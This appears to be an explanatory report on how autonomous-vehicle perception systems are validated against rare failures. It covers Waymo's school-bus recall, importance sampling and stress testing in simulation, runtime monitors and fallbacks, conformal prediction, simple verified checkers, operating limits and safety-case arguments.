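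A comparison with human drivers requires knowing how often they illegally pass school buses per encounter. Waymo's safety board looked at the human rate before deciding on the recall, but the filing gives neither that rate nor the number of encounters Waymo's own cars had. The human rate may well be high. On 12 January, five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, but a rate can't be calculated from one incident that became known because of a violation.

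Encounters with closed freeways should be easier to count than encounters with smoke, because road authorities plan many closures and operators know their cars' routes. Fire-service records could show where a car might have encountered smoke, but not how thick it was when the car arrived.

### Safer overall, with known conditions still open

Waymo's figures imply that its taxis had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This is a strong argument for replacing human drivers with its taxis on the streets they already serve. Illegal passes of school buses would cancel only a small part of the benefit, unless they are far more frequent or dangerous than in the example above.

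The same figures don't show whether the cars stop for school buses. Waymo similarly describes its crash comparison as a check after release that isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. The company says it decides that through its safety case before it releases each configuration.

Waymo's school-bus defect deserves attention even if it hardly changes the total harm its cars cause. Giving it little attention would be reasonable if the harm per failure were well known, but it isn't. Twelve illegal passes without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision risk of up to 22% per pass. The true risk is probably far lower, but the crash record is too small to show it. Waymo can also correct how its cars behave around school buses while keeping the lower crash rate everywhere else.

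## Searching for rare failures in simulation and targeted tests

In a simulator, testers can make a pedestrian step out in front of a low sun in every run, instead of waiting for this to happen on the road, and a crash harms nobody. This makes it practical to look for rare failures, but the number found under such chosen conditions does not show how many to expect in real use. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, separate three tasks: finding any input that makes a system fail, finding the most likely such input, and estimating the probability of failure. A search can find a failing input without helping to estimate that probability.

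### What plain random simulation costs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw situations at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, and count the failures. With N independent runs and a true failure probability p,

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (N · p))

For a failure probability of one in a million and a relative standard error of 10%, this gives

N ≈ 1 / (0.000001 × 0.1²) = 100 million runs

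Testers need to see about 100 failures to measure the failure rate, which takes more runs than showing that the rate is below a limit. Three million runs without a failure would be enough to claim a rate below one in a million.

If each run covers 30 seconds of driving and the simulator works at real-time speed, one computer would need about 95 years to finish the runs, and 1,000 computers would need about five weeks. The developers would have to repeat them after every important software update.

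### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by making dangerous situations more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards.

1. Write down f(x), which describes how often each situation x occurs in real use.
2. Choose a second distribution, g(x), in which dangerous situations are more common, and draw the test runs from it.
3. Give each failure the weight f(x)/g(x). A situation that is 1,000 times as common in the test as in real use gets a weight of 1/1,000.
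4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of runs n:

p̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1 encounter in 10,000 takes place on a wet road in low sun, and a detector fails in 1% of those encounters and never elsewhere. Its true failure probability is then one in a million per encounter. Testers who suspect that low sun causes failures include it in half of their 20,000 runs.

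| | Low sun, wet road | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters (f) | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of test runs (g) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight (f/g) | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is again about 10%, but with 5,000 times fewer runs than plain simulation.

### How a search can miss a failure region

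Suppose the detector has a second weakness that nobody suspects. Another 1 encounter in 10,000 takes place in thick fog, where the detector fails 2% of the time, so the true failure probability is three in a million. The testers' 10,000 other runs contain about one foggy encounter and have a 98% chance of including no failure in fog. In that case, the testers will report one in a million with a standard error of 10%, although the true figure is three times as high.

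In the remaining 2% of cases, a failure in fog occurs. It has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, more than 30 times too high. The method is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but testers usually run it once, and the most likely result is a precise figure that is too low.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, produced this error in an experiment with two known failure regions. They chose g with the cross-entropy method, a standard algorithm that runs a batch of tests, picks out the most dangerous ones, shifts g towards them and repeats. Because g could have only one peak, the algorithm settled on one of the two regions. Its estimate was about 50% too low, while the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. The same algorithm did well with two peaks, but choosing two requires some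 idea of how many failure regions there are.

A related method splits a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Testers might first estimate how often two cars come within three seconds of a collision, then how often those cases get within two seconds, and so on. They then multiply the results. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) says this turns one hard estimate into several easier ones. But in Arief and colleagues' experiment, a version of this method also gave an estimate 30% to 40% too low.

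Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper limit on the probability of failure. They train a network to draw a boundary that encloses all the failures, then calculate the probability of everything inside it. The result is guaranteed to be an upper limit only if making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. That is plausible when a car in front brakes harder, but less so for a detector, which might miss a person at dusk and find the same person at night, when the headlights stand out more.

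### Rare-event tests of driving systems

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) made an early large-scale use of importance sampling on a complete driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated six cars on two kilometres of a Californian motorway. In the main experiment, the car under test steered using rendered camera images and lidar data. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. The cross-entropy method then adjusted where the cars started, how fast they went and how their drivers behaved. The adjusted scenarios boxed in the tested car and sped up the vehicles behind it by 20%.

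Importance sampling produced only 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. It also gave lower estimates of their probability in seven of eight comparisons. In one, with 50,000 runs per method, importance sampling put the probability of a dangerous event at 19 in 100,000 (standard error 3), and plain simulation put it at 43 in 100,000 (standard error 9). Chance may explain the pattern, because the comparisons count many of the same events with slightly different limits. But the same pattern would appear if importance sampling had missed a region where failures occur. A year later, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied the approach to a commercial system, Comma AI's OpenPilot.

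Weights can also vary widely when runs are long and involve many vehicles. Each random choice in a run contributes a ratio, its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test, and the run's weight is the product of these ratios. If a test makes each of 50 choices twice as likely as in real traffic, the weight is 1/2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵. Other runs can have very large weights, and a handful of them then determine the estimate.

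In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by making few changes to the simulated traffic. The vehicles around the tested car behave naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability learned by a neural network. To train the network, they discarded the moments when no crash was near, which in most of their experiments made up more than 99% of the data. They then compared how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

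| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Natural ÷ trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among vehicles that existed only in the computer.

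In the motorway simulation, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, so the weights are essential for estimating the natural crash rate. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with the result of 234 million runs in natural traffic. Feng and colleagues also tried a variant in which the network learned from the same traffic it was producing. It underestimated the crash rate, but they could tell only because they had the natural-traffic result for comparison. This check isn't available for a system whose failures are so rare that simulating enough natural traffic is impractical.

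The speed-up figures apply to crashes caused by the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout but not the weather, so their results don't show how often glare or fog would make a car fail to detect a person.

The more recent *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to AI agents and to much rarer events, as rare as one in a billion, with independent estimates for comparison.

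### Why a count of found failures is not a rate

Moss and colleagues tested a neural network that locates the runway in camera images as an autonomous cargo aircraft approaches to land. A flight simulator drew the runway as it would look from a given distance and approach angle. After each round of tests, a program updated a statistical map of the distances and angles at which the network failed. It then chose new tests where the map was uncertain, along the edges of known failure regions, and inside likely failure regions.

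The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, or 57%. Weighting the tests by how often an aircraft would fly such approaches gives an estimated failure probability of 0.58%, so 999 random tests would have contained about six failures. Treating 57% as the failure rate would overstate the danger about a hundredfold. The 571 failures are also not all separate faults, because many of the tests fell in the same few regions.

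The 0.58% estimate also depends heavily on the assumed distribution of approach angles, as Moss and colleagues stress. They assumed a bell curve around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, but recorded flights could supply a better distribution. They varied only angle and distance, so the estimate doesn't cover rain or an unfamiliar airport.

Adaptive stress testing drops the weighting and looks only for failures. A program learns by trial and error to disturb a system's inputs until it causes a crash. The program receives a higher reward for likelier disturbances. If a run ends without a crash, it receives a penalty that is larger the further apart the vehicles stayed. The output is a set of disturbances that lead to a crash, each with a measure of how likely it is.

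Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In each simulated run, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to the truck's perceived position of that vehicle. They also tried a diffusion model, a type of generative network, and trained it repeatedly on the most dangerous runs found so far.

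| Method | Runs | Share with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% |

The random runs put an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision probability at 95% confidence, if real errors follow the same distribution as those in the runs. The 94.6% therefore measures how good the search is at causing crashes, and any improvement to the search raises it even if the truck stays the same.

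The failures are still useful to engineers. Warner and colleagues grouped the crash-causing errors by their pattern over time and found that errors in estimating the distance ahead mattered more than sideways errors, which can help a perception team decide what to improve first. In five of the nine crashes the diffusion model found, the truck could still have braked in time, which suggests a fault in the planner.

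But a search can find the same failure repeatedly. Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing tended to settle on one pattern, while the diffusion model found failures that were more varied and more likely to occur, but used over 20 times as much computation per crash. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that such searches usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of scenarios in which only 4 were distinct, and another 48 differed from them only in objects irrelevant to how the car should drive.

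Defect-based test selection starts from the kinds of mistake a system is likely to make. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, adapted it from ordinary software testing in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality and identify the type of defect it can expose. One such measure is the share of all pairs of conditions that occur in the test set.
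2. If the test set falls short of the target, collect or generate the missing examples.
3. Run the network on the new examples. If it does worse on them than on the old ones, they have exposed a weakness, so keep them.
4. Repeat with another measure.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs. The network missed 3.3% of the signs in test images without snow, and 32.6% when they added synthetic snow. If the synthetic snow were a fair copy of real snow and 1% of stop signs appeared in snow, the overall miss rate would rise only to about 3.6%. The 32.6% figure is the one to act on, but it doesn't describe the network's average performance.

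Sahu and Carlan's second example, a network that marks railway tracks in images, shows that a test set can score high on coverage even when the list of conditions omits one that matters. The test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, a coverage of 99.7%, but the labels didn't include fog. When Sahu and Carlan added synthetic fog, the overlap between the marked and the real track fell from 58% to 44%.

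### Failure probability per scenario

Car developers increasingly test in scenarios, such as "a vehicle cuts in" or "a pedestrian steps out from behind a van", instead of accumulating miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that nobody knows when to stop such tests or how much risk remains afterwards. They propose measuring the probability of failure per randomly selected scenario:

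θ = Σ θᵢ · Oᵢ

where θᵢ is the probability of failure in scenarios of type i, and Oᵢ is the share of that type in real driving. Testers can measure each θᵢ with as many targeted tests as they like, and with importance sampling inside a type. The sum also needs every Oᵢ, which scenario tests don't provide, and those shares change with new roads and roadworks. Like any such average, it leaves out the types that nobody has thought of.

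Zhao and colleagues also compared how well scenario-based and mile-based testing find faults. They treat driving as a series of randomly drawn scenarios. Suppose testers distinguish 100 types of scenario and can run 10,000 tests. Under the scenario-based plan, they run 100 tests of each type. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of the scenarios of a single type. These figures are invented, but the formulas come from the paper.

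| Share of the faulty type in real driving | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that scenario-based tests find it | Failures per scenario if the fault remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% | Nearly 100% | 63% | 1 in 500 |

Scenario-based testing is much better at finding the rare fault, so a team that cares about rare critical events has good reason to use it. Random driving is better at finding the common fault, which causes 200 times as many failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always superior. If a perception fault is equally likely in every type of scenario, targeted tests help only if they trigger it more often than ordinary driving does.

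### Does the simulator make the same mistakes as the road?

The main objection to all these methods is that they measure failures in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between failure-rate estimates from simulation and from real tests into three parts: sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real test, and the simulator's bias, which is the difference between the two true failure rates. More simulated runs reduce only the first part. If a simulator doesn't model how light scatters on a dirty windscreen, more runs won't reveal the failures that this scattering causes.

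Many simulators don't use images and instead pass a list of objects straight to the driving software, as in Nascimento and colleagues' junction tests, so someone has to choose the perception errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) assumes that simulated cars overlook a hazard at a junction with a probability of either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and accidents are visibly more likely at the higher probability.

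Warner and colleagues tried to address this by treating their position errors as an upper limit. They argue that if a real sensor's errors are no larger, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. But their model calculates the probability of the error at each moment separately, whereas real perception errors tend to persist from one moment to the next. In the model, an error of more than two standard deviations in the same direction has a probability of about 2.3%, and ten such errors in a row about 4 in 10¹⁷. A sensor could therefore stay within the limit on average and still cause crashes that the model treats as practically impossible.

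Simulators that render images test the detector itself, but on artificial pictures. There is little evidence on how well errors on such pictures match errors on real ones. In NIST's stop-sign study, a small number of real drives showed degradation consistent with the simulation but did not provide failure rates. Moss and colleagues call validating simulators an important research challenge, and suggest flying some of the safe test points and comparing the outputs. Sahu and Carlan leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data.

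Developers can now also use generative world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded drives to generate new street video, for instance with snow or a child running out. This video can look more natural than a conventional simulator's, but that doesn't show that a detector will fail on it as often as on real images. Because a world model learns from recordings, it also has little basis for generating conditions that the recordings lack. If neither its training data nor the detector's include anyone in a yellow raincoat, the simulation may never produce the pedestrian whom the detector would miss. Testers also need to know each person's true position in the generated video, which a conventional simulator records automatically.

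Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check for any simulator, illustrated with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. The calculated confidence is 83%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it only to 91%. After the developers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes. They then use it to run 50,000 scenarios and get a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 3.0%.

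That interval applies to the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 5.4%. The simulated runs can narrow this range only for someone who already trusts the simulator.

Comparing a simulator's failure rate with the rate in real tests is almost useless when failures are rare. Suppose a car fails in 1 real scenario in 1,000, but the simulator puts the rate at one in a million. There is a 61% chance that 500 real scenarios contain no failure at all. The two estimates would then agree almost perfectly, even though the simulator's is too low by a factor of 1,000. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that trust in a simulator also has to rest on the quality of its physical models and of its development.

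Even when the failure rates in simulation and in real recordings are equal, the failures themselves can differ. Suppose testers rebuild 1,000 recorded encounters in a simulator, and the detector misses 50 people in the recordings and 50 in the simulation, but only 10 people are missed in both. The rates match, but the simulation reproduces only a fifth of the real misses. Searching for failures makes the mismatch worse, because the search concentrates on whatever makes the detector fail, including rendering flaws. Comparing the same encounters one by one would reveal the mismatch, and it needs far fewer real failures than comparing two tiny rates.

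Testers should therefore treat a failure found in simulation as a suggestion for a real test. If a search indicates that the detector misses people in front of a low sun on a wet road, testers can stage that scene on a track with a dummy. The result doesn't depend on the simulator's quality. They can then use weather and traffic records to estimate how often the condition occurs. A false alarm from the simulator takes up some of the team's time on the track. Zhao and colleagues consider a missed failure catastrophic, because a hazard that the simulator can't reproduce never gets onto the list of scenes to stage.

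## Monitors, fallbacks and limits on where the system operates

Even a thorough search will miss some triggering conditions before a car goes into service. Designers therefore add measures that work while the car is driving. A runtime monitor signals when the perception system's output is unreliable, and a fallback, such as braking or alerting a driver, then replaces normal driving. Developers can also keep the car away from conditions it handles badly. If these measures work in the conditions where the network fails, safety depends less on the network's average accuracy.

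### From an unusual input to an accident

Suppose a car meets an unusual condition C, and the network makes a dangerous error E. An accident follows if the monitor doesn't notice the error, or if it does but the fallback fails. The residual risk per encounter is

risk = P(C) · P(E | C) · [m + (1 − m) · u]

where m is the probability that the monitor misses the error and u is the probability that the fallback fails after an alarm. Both have to be the values for errors under condition C.

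Suppose C occurs in 1 encounter in 10,000, the network errs in 20% of those encounters, and the monitor misses 5% of the errors. If the fallback always works, the residual risk is

0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.000001

or one in a million, compared with 20 in a million without a monitor. If the monitor misses 50% of the errors under C, the risk is ten times higher. The fallback matters too. With a monitor that misses 5% and a fallback that fails one time in ten, the risk is 2.9 in a million.

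The monitor's average score, like the network's, barely reflects performance under C. An overall test would hardly distinguish a monitor that misses 5% of the network's errors under C from one that misses 50%. Suppose the network also errs in 1 ordinary encounter in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. A million encounters then contain about 1,000 ordinary errors and 20 errors under C. If the monitor misses 10 of the 20, its overall miss rate is 60 in 1,020, or 5.9%, compared with 5% if it misses only 1.

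The value of m can also change when developers retrain the network. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car driven by a neural network, with a separate lidar monitor that could trigger emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through the same 2,400 scenarios. In normal traffic, the best version crashed 0.29 times per kilometre without the monitor, compared with 0.50 for an earlier version. But the monitor prevented only 57% of the best version's crashes, compared with 76% of the earlier one's. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the better network had 26% fewer crashes than the earlier one without the monitor, but 18% more with it, because more of its remaining errors were of kinds the monitor couldn't handle.

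Combining the new network's crash rate with the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated crashes by 39%. The simulated car crashed far more often than any real car, and Terrosi and colleagues present the numbers only to show that the effect can occur. A monitor's decline doesn't always outweigh the improvement in the system it monitors. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes a simulated robot whose success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0% with training. After training, its monitor overlooked 50% of failures of one type, up from 31%, but these overlooked failures still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of runs. Developers therefore have to test the network and monitor together after each update.

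### What monitors detect

An out-of-distribution detector compares new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the detector has to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure, and slow ones, such as plants growing in a field. One common method treats the network's internal values for an image as a point in a high-dimensional space and measures its distance to the nearest training examples.

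But an unfamiliar input is an unreliable sign of an error. A network may correctly recognise a new model of van and miss a half-hidden pedestrian of a kind that appeared thousands of times in its training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested three standard out-of-distribution methods as monitors for a detector, using everyday photographs of people. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the images. When a monitor rejected suspicious images, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the remaining images.

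A monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on the detector's misses did much better, raising the share of people detected in accepted images to 84.5%. In images with rain, snow or fog, where a car would need the monitor most, that share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The monitor therefore reduced the share of people missed in accepted images by 57% on ordinary photographs and by 16% in bad weather.

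Uncertainty estimates can also trigger alarms. The simplest estimate is the detector's own score, but a missed pedestrian may have no box and therefore no score. Another is the disagreement between several separately trained networks, which takes more computation.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how well monitors recognise a detector's misses on nuScenes driving data. A monitor had to flag every lidar frame where the detector missed at least one road user within a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long. Treating low detector scores as a warning did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses contained more objects and so had higher top scores. The best monitor used patterns in the detector's internal values over four successive frames.

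| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Frames without a miss that it also flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | Over 90% |

About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. A monitor set to catch 95% of these would raise an alarm in 79% of all frames, which is too often for a car to stop each time. Many of the misses were probably harmless, and a car could respond to alarms less drastically. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend their monitor as a supplement to other evidence. Still, at a tolerable false-alarm rate, the monitor's miss rate is far higher than the 5% in the worked example.

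### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction adds a range to a network's answer, such as its estimate of the distance to a pedestrian, with a guarantee on how often the range contains the true value.

1. Developers run the network on n examples that they kept out of training and record the size of each error.
2. They choose a permitted failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
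3. For each new image X, the system reports the range C(X), from q below the network's estimate to q above it.

With 999 examples and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest error. If that is 1.2 metres and the network estimates 30 metres, the range is 28.8 to 31.2 metres. The true distance Y satisfies

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network, even an inaccurate one, as long as the new example comes from the same source as the other 999. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest.

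The 95% is an average over all inputs, because it comes from ranking the new error among errors of every kind. If 0.2% of pedestrians stand in front of a low sun, the range could be wrong for every one of them and the guarantee would still hold.

A guarantee for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Almost no image occurs twice, so the data cannot rule out that the right answer for one image differs sharply from the answers for similar images. If a method guaranteed that the range it gives for each input had a 95% chance of containing the right answer, whatever the distribution of the data, its ranges would need to have infinite average length. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), such a range would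 have to include any given answer, however absurd, with a probability of at least 95%.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, which applies to every group that makes up at least a share δ of the inputs. An overall failure rate of αδ keeps each such group's failure rate at or below α, because a group's failure rate can't exceed the overall rate divided by the group's share. They proved that no method can do much better. For groups as rare as 1 in 10,000 and α = 5%, this means an overall coverage of 99.9995%. Under the ranking rule, developers would need at least 199,999 examples to get a finite range, and with that minimum the range would extend as far as the largest error among them.

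The proof concerns groups that nobody has named in advance. Developers can calibrate separately for a known condition if they have enough data on it. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) used a related method that picks the highest score threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a limit, here 20%. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the share back to 20%, but with 43 to 117 false positives per image. The detector had been trained on everyday photographs, so one trained on driving images might produce fewer false positives.

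Separate thresholds also require the car to detect which condition it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried camera-based weather estimators, but these could not isolate fog. In their other test, fog was the only weather condition where a single shared threshold exceeded the budget.

Conformal methods for bounding boxes often give guarantees only for objects the detector has found. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, enlarged predicted boxes to contain the whole object with a guaranteed probability. They allowed a 10% failure rate for each of a box's four coordinates, so the guarantee for the whole box was only 60%. Measured coverage on three driving datasets was 69% to 77%. Enlarging the boxes corrected fewer badly placed detections on the dataset that differed from the detector's training data.

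### A simple checker beside the network

A checker that fails in the same fog as the network adds little, so engineers look for one that works differently and is simple enough to analyse. The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverified component with a simple, verified one that takes over near an unsafe state. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply it to obstacle detection. Their checker groups lidar points into obstacles by geometric rules, without machine learning. Within its stated limits, it is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

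y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.3 metres. The checker is then certain to detect a half-metre obstacle up to 20 metres away. By the stopping-distance formula in NIST's stop-sign study, a car on a dry road with a one-second reaction time can stop within 20 metres from about 40 km/h, so the guarantee would protect against such obstacles only up to that speed. It would not cover a person lying on the road with a height of 25 centimetres at any distance.

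The checker detects objects but doesn't identify them. In an earlier design, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the checker could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, which made the car overcautious. The newer design first sends the safety limits back to the learned planner and checks the revised plan. The car falls back on the verified safe action only if that plan also fails the check. The proof that every action is safe doesn't rely on the network, but it assumes that a safe action always exists and that the checker is working within its operating limits. Heavy fog or dirt on the lidar can take the checker outside those limits.

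Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show why simplicity also helps with the arithmetic. If two complex channels fail on shares pA and pB of inputs, the probability that both fail is

pA · pB + Cov(θA, θB)

where θA and θB are each channel's chance of failing on a particular input. The covariance is positive when the same inputs are difficult for both, and it is hard to measure.

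For a checker simple enough to be free of faults, pB can instead stand for the probability that it contains any fault at all. Then

P(both fail) ≤ pA · pB

even if a faulty checker fails every time the network does. Whether the checker has a fault doesn't depend on the input the car happens to meet, so there is no covariance to add. If the network fails on 1 input in 1,000 and engineers are 99% sure that the checker is faultless, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Retraining the network may change pA but not pB, which avoids the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found.

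The bound averages over a 99% chance that the checker catches every failure and a 1% chance that it is useless. Littlewood and Rushby had in mind systems like the one at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a simple hard-wired system backs up about 100,000 lines of software. A lidar checker could be faultless only for obstacles its sensor can detect, so the bound doesn't cover a person hidden behind a van.

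### Operating limits and staged deployment

Restricting the operational design domain reduces P(C). An operator whose cars have trouble with low sun can park them when the sun is low. This limit is easy to enforce because the sun's position can be calculated from the date, time and place. A ban on driving in fog requires a way to detect fog, and if the detector misses fog in 10% of cases, a tenth of the original exposure remains. The alleged defect in Tesla's degradation detection is a failure of this kind.

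Lower speed helps in every condition. By the NIST formula, a car on a dry road needs about 27 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, the car can stop in time only from the lower speed.

Factories have long relied on such limits, with safety cages, light barriers and robots that move more slowly than they could. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, note that these measures are safe but restrict production, and avoiding this restriction is the main attraction of learned person detectors. In their project, a detector stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They specified its operating conditions numerically, including a walking speed of up to 1.6 metres a second, which excludes a running worker. If such a system took half a second to detect someone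 and stop the arm, the person could walk 0.8 metres in that time, so detection would have to begin while they were at least that far out of the arm's reach.

A taxi service that parks its cars for an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset loses only two hours of service a day, but in winter these can fall in the rush hour. Passengers who then drive themselves face the same low sun, so the restriction may move some of the risk instead of removing it.

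In a staged deployment, a company starts with a few cars, a small area or supervising drivers, and expands as evidence accumulates. This limits how many people an unknown fault can harm, but it doesn't prove that the next stage is safe. After n encounters without harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n (the rule of three). At that rate, a next stage of the same size would have three harmful events on average, and one ten times as large would have 30. Smaller steps take longer and reduce the company's revenue.

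Monitor alarms make each stage more informative. In the worked example, a million encounters contain about 20 errors under condition C, of which 19 trigger an alarm and one goes unnoticed. Developers who review the alarms can learn about the condition before it causes an accident. But if the monitor misses half the errors, ten trigger an alarm and ten go unnoticed. Developers can't tell from the alarms alone which case applies, so they also have to check a sample of drives without alarms. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets in Assurance Cases*, propose combining runtime measures and test results in one quantitative argument.

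### When stopping is unsafe

Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a reactor or a robot arm, but a car that stops in a motorway lane, on a railway crossing or in thick smoke may be in more danger than before. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so some military aircraft carry a simple backup system that does little more than fly them home.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore scores a monitor on the safety it adds, the hazard that remains and the availability it costs. A monitor that never let the car leave the garage would do very well on the first two. On the road, false alarms also add to the risk itself:

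total risk = P(C) · P(E | C) · [m + (1 − m) · u] + a · v

where a is the probability of a false alarm per encounter and v is the probability that a needless fallback causes an accident. If 1 encounter in 1,000 brings a false alarm, and 1 needless stop in 1,000 leads to an accident, false alarms add one in a million. That is as much as the residual risk in the worked example. Making the monitor more sensitive could halve the errors it misses and save 0.5 in a million. If it also tripled the false alarms, it would add two in a million.

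Milder fallbacks reduce v. A car can slow down or leave a larger gap while the monitor's output is uncertain, and stop only if the uncertainty persists. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car has to find free space and a gap in the traffic. If it uses the same blinded cameras to find them, u will be high in the conditions that set off the alarm. A separate radar or a stored map of stopping places would help, although a map can't show whether someone is standing there.

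## Building a safety argument that covers rare triggering conditions

In a safety case, a team has to explain why its evidence, such as a high recall figure, a long test record and a working monitor, shows that the car is safe enough. The team links each piece of evidence to a claim and has to give reasons for believing the claim holds in conditions that rarely or never came up in testing.

### The contract and what testing can support

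Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the ideal claim as a contract:

for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the vehicle, for instance that it is daytime and the lens is clean. M(i) is the network's output for input i. G stands for the guarantees the output must meet, for instance that every pedestrian within 50 metres has a box. At night A is false and the contract doesn't cover the output, so the developers also have to show that the car won't drive at night.

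A single input that meets A and breaks G disproves the contract, and the searches in simulation look for exactly such inputs. Passed tests can't prove it, because there are far too many possible images to try. Developers therefore fall back on a probabilistic version, which Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes as

Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A and G ÷ Σ P(i) over inputs that meet A ≥ AC

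P(i) is how often input i occurs, and AC is the lowest acceptable probability that the system meets its guarantees. Burton notes that nobody can perfectly describe P, the operational profile, for a task like automated driving. In practice, testers divide the number of failures by the number of tests, which treats every test input as equally common.

Whether a system passes can depend on the unknown profile. Suppose AC is 99.9%, and a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in front of a low sun and 0.06% of all others. If low sun accounts for 0.2% of encounters, the detector misses just under 0.1% of pedestrians overall and passes, but if low sun accounts for 1%, it misses 0.26% and fails.

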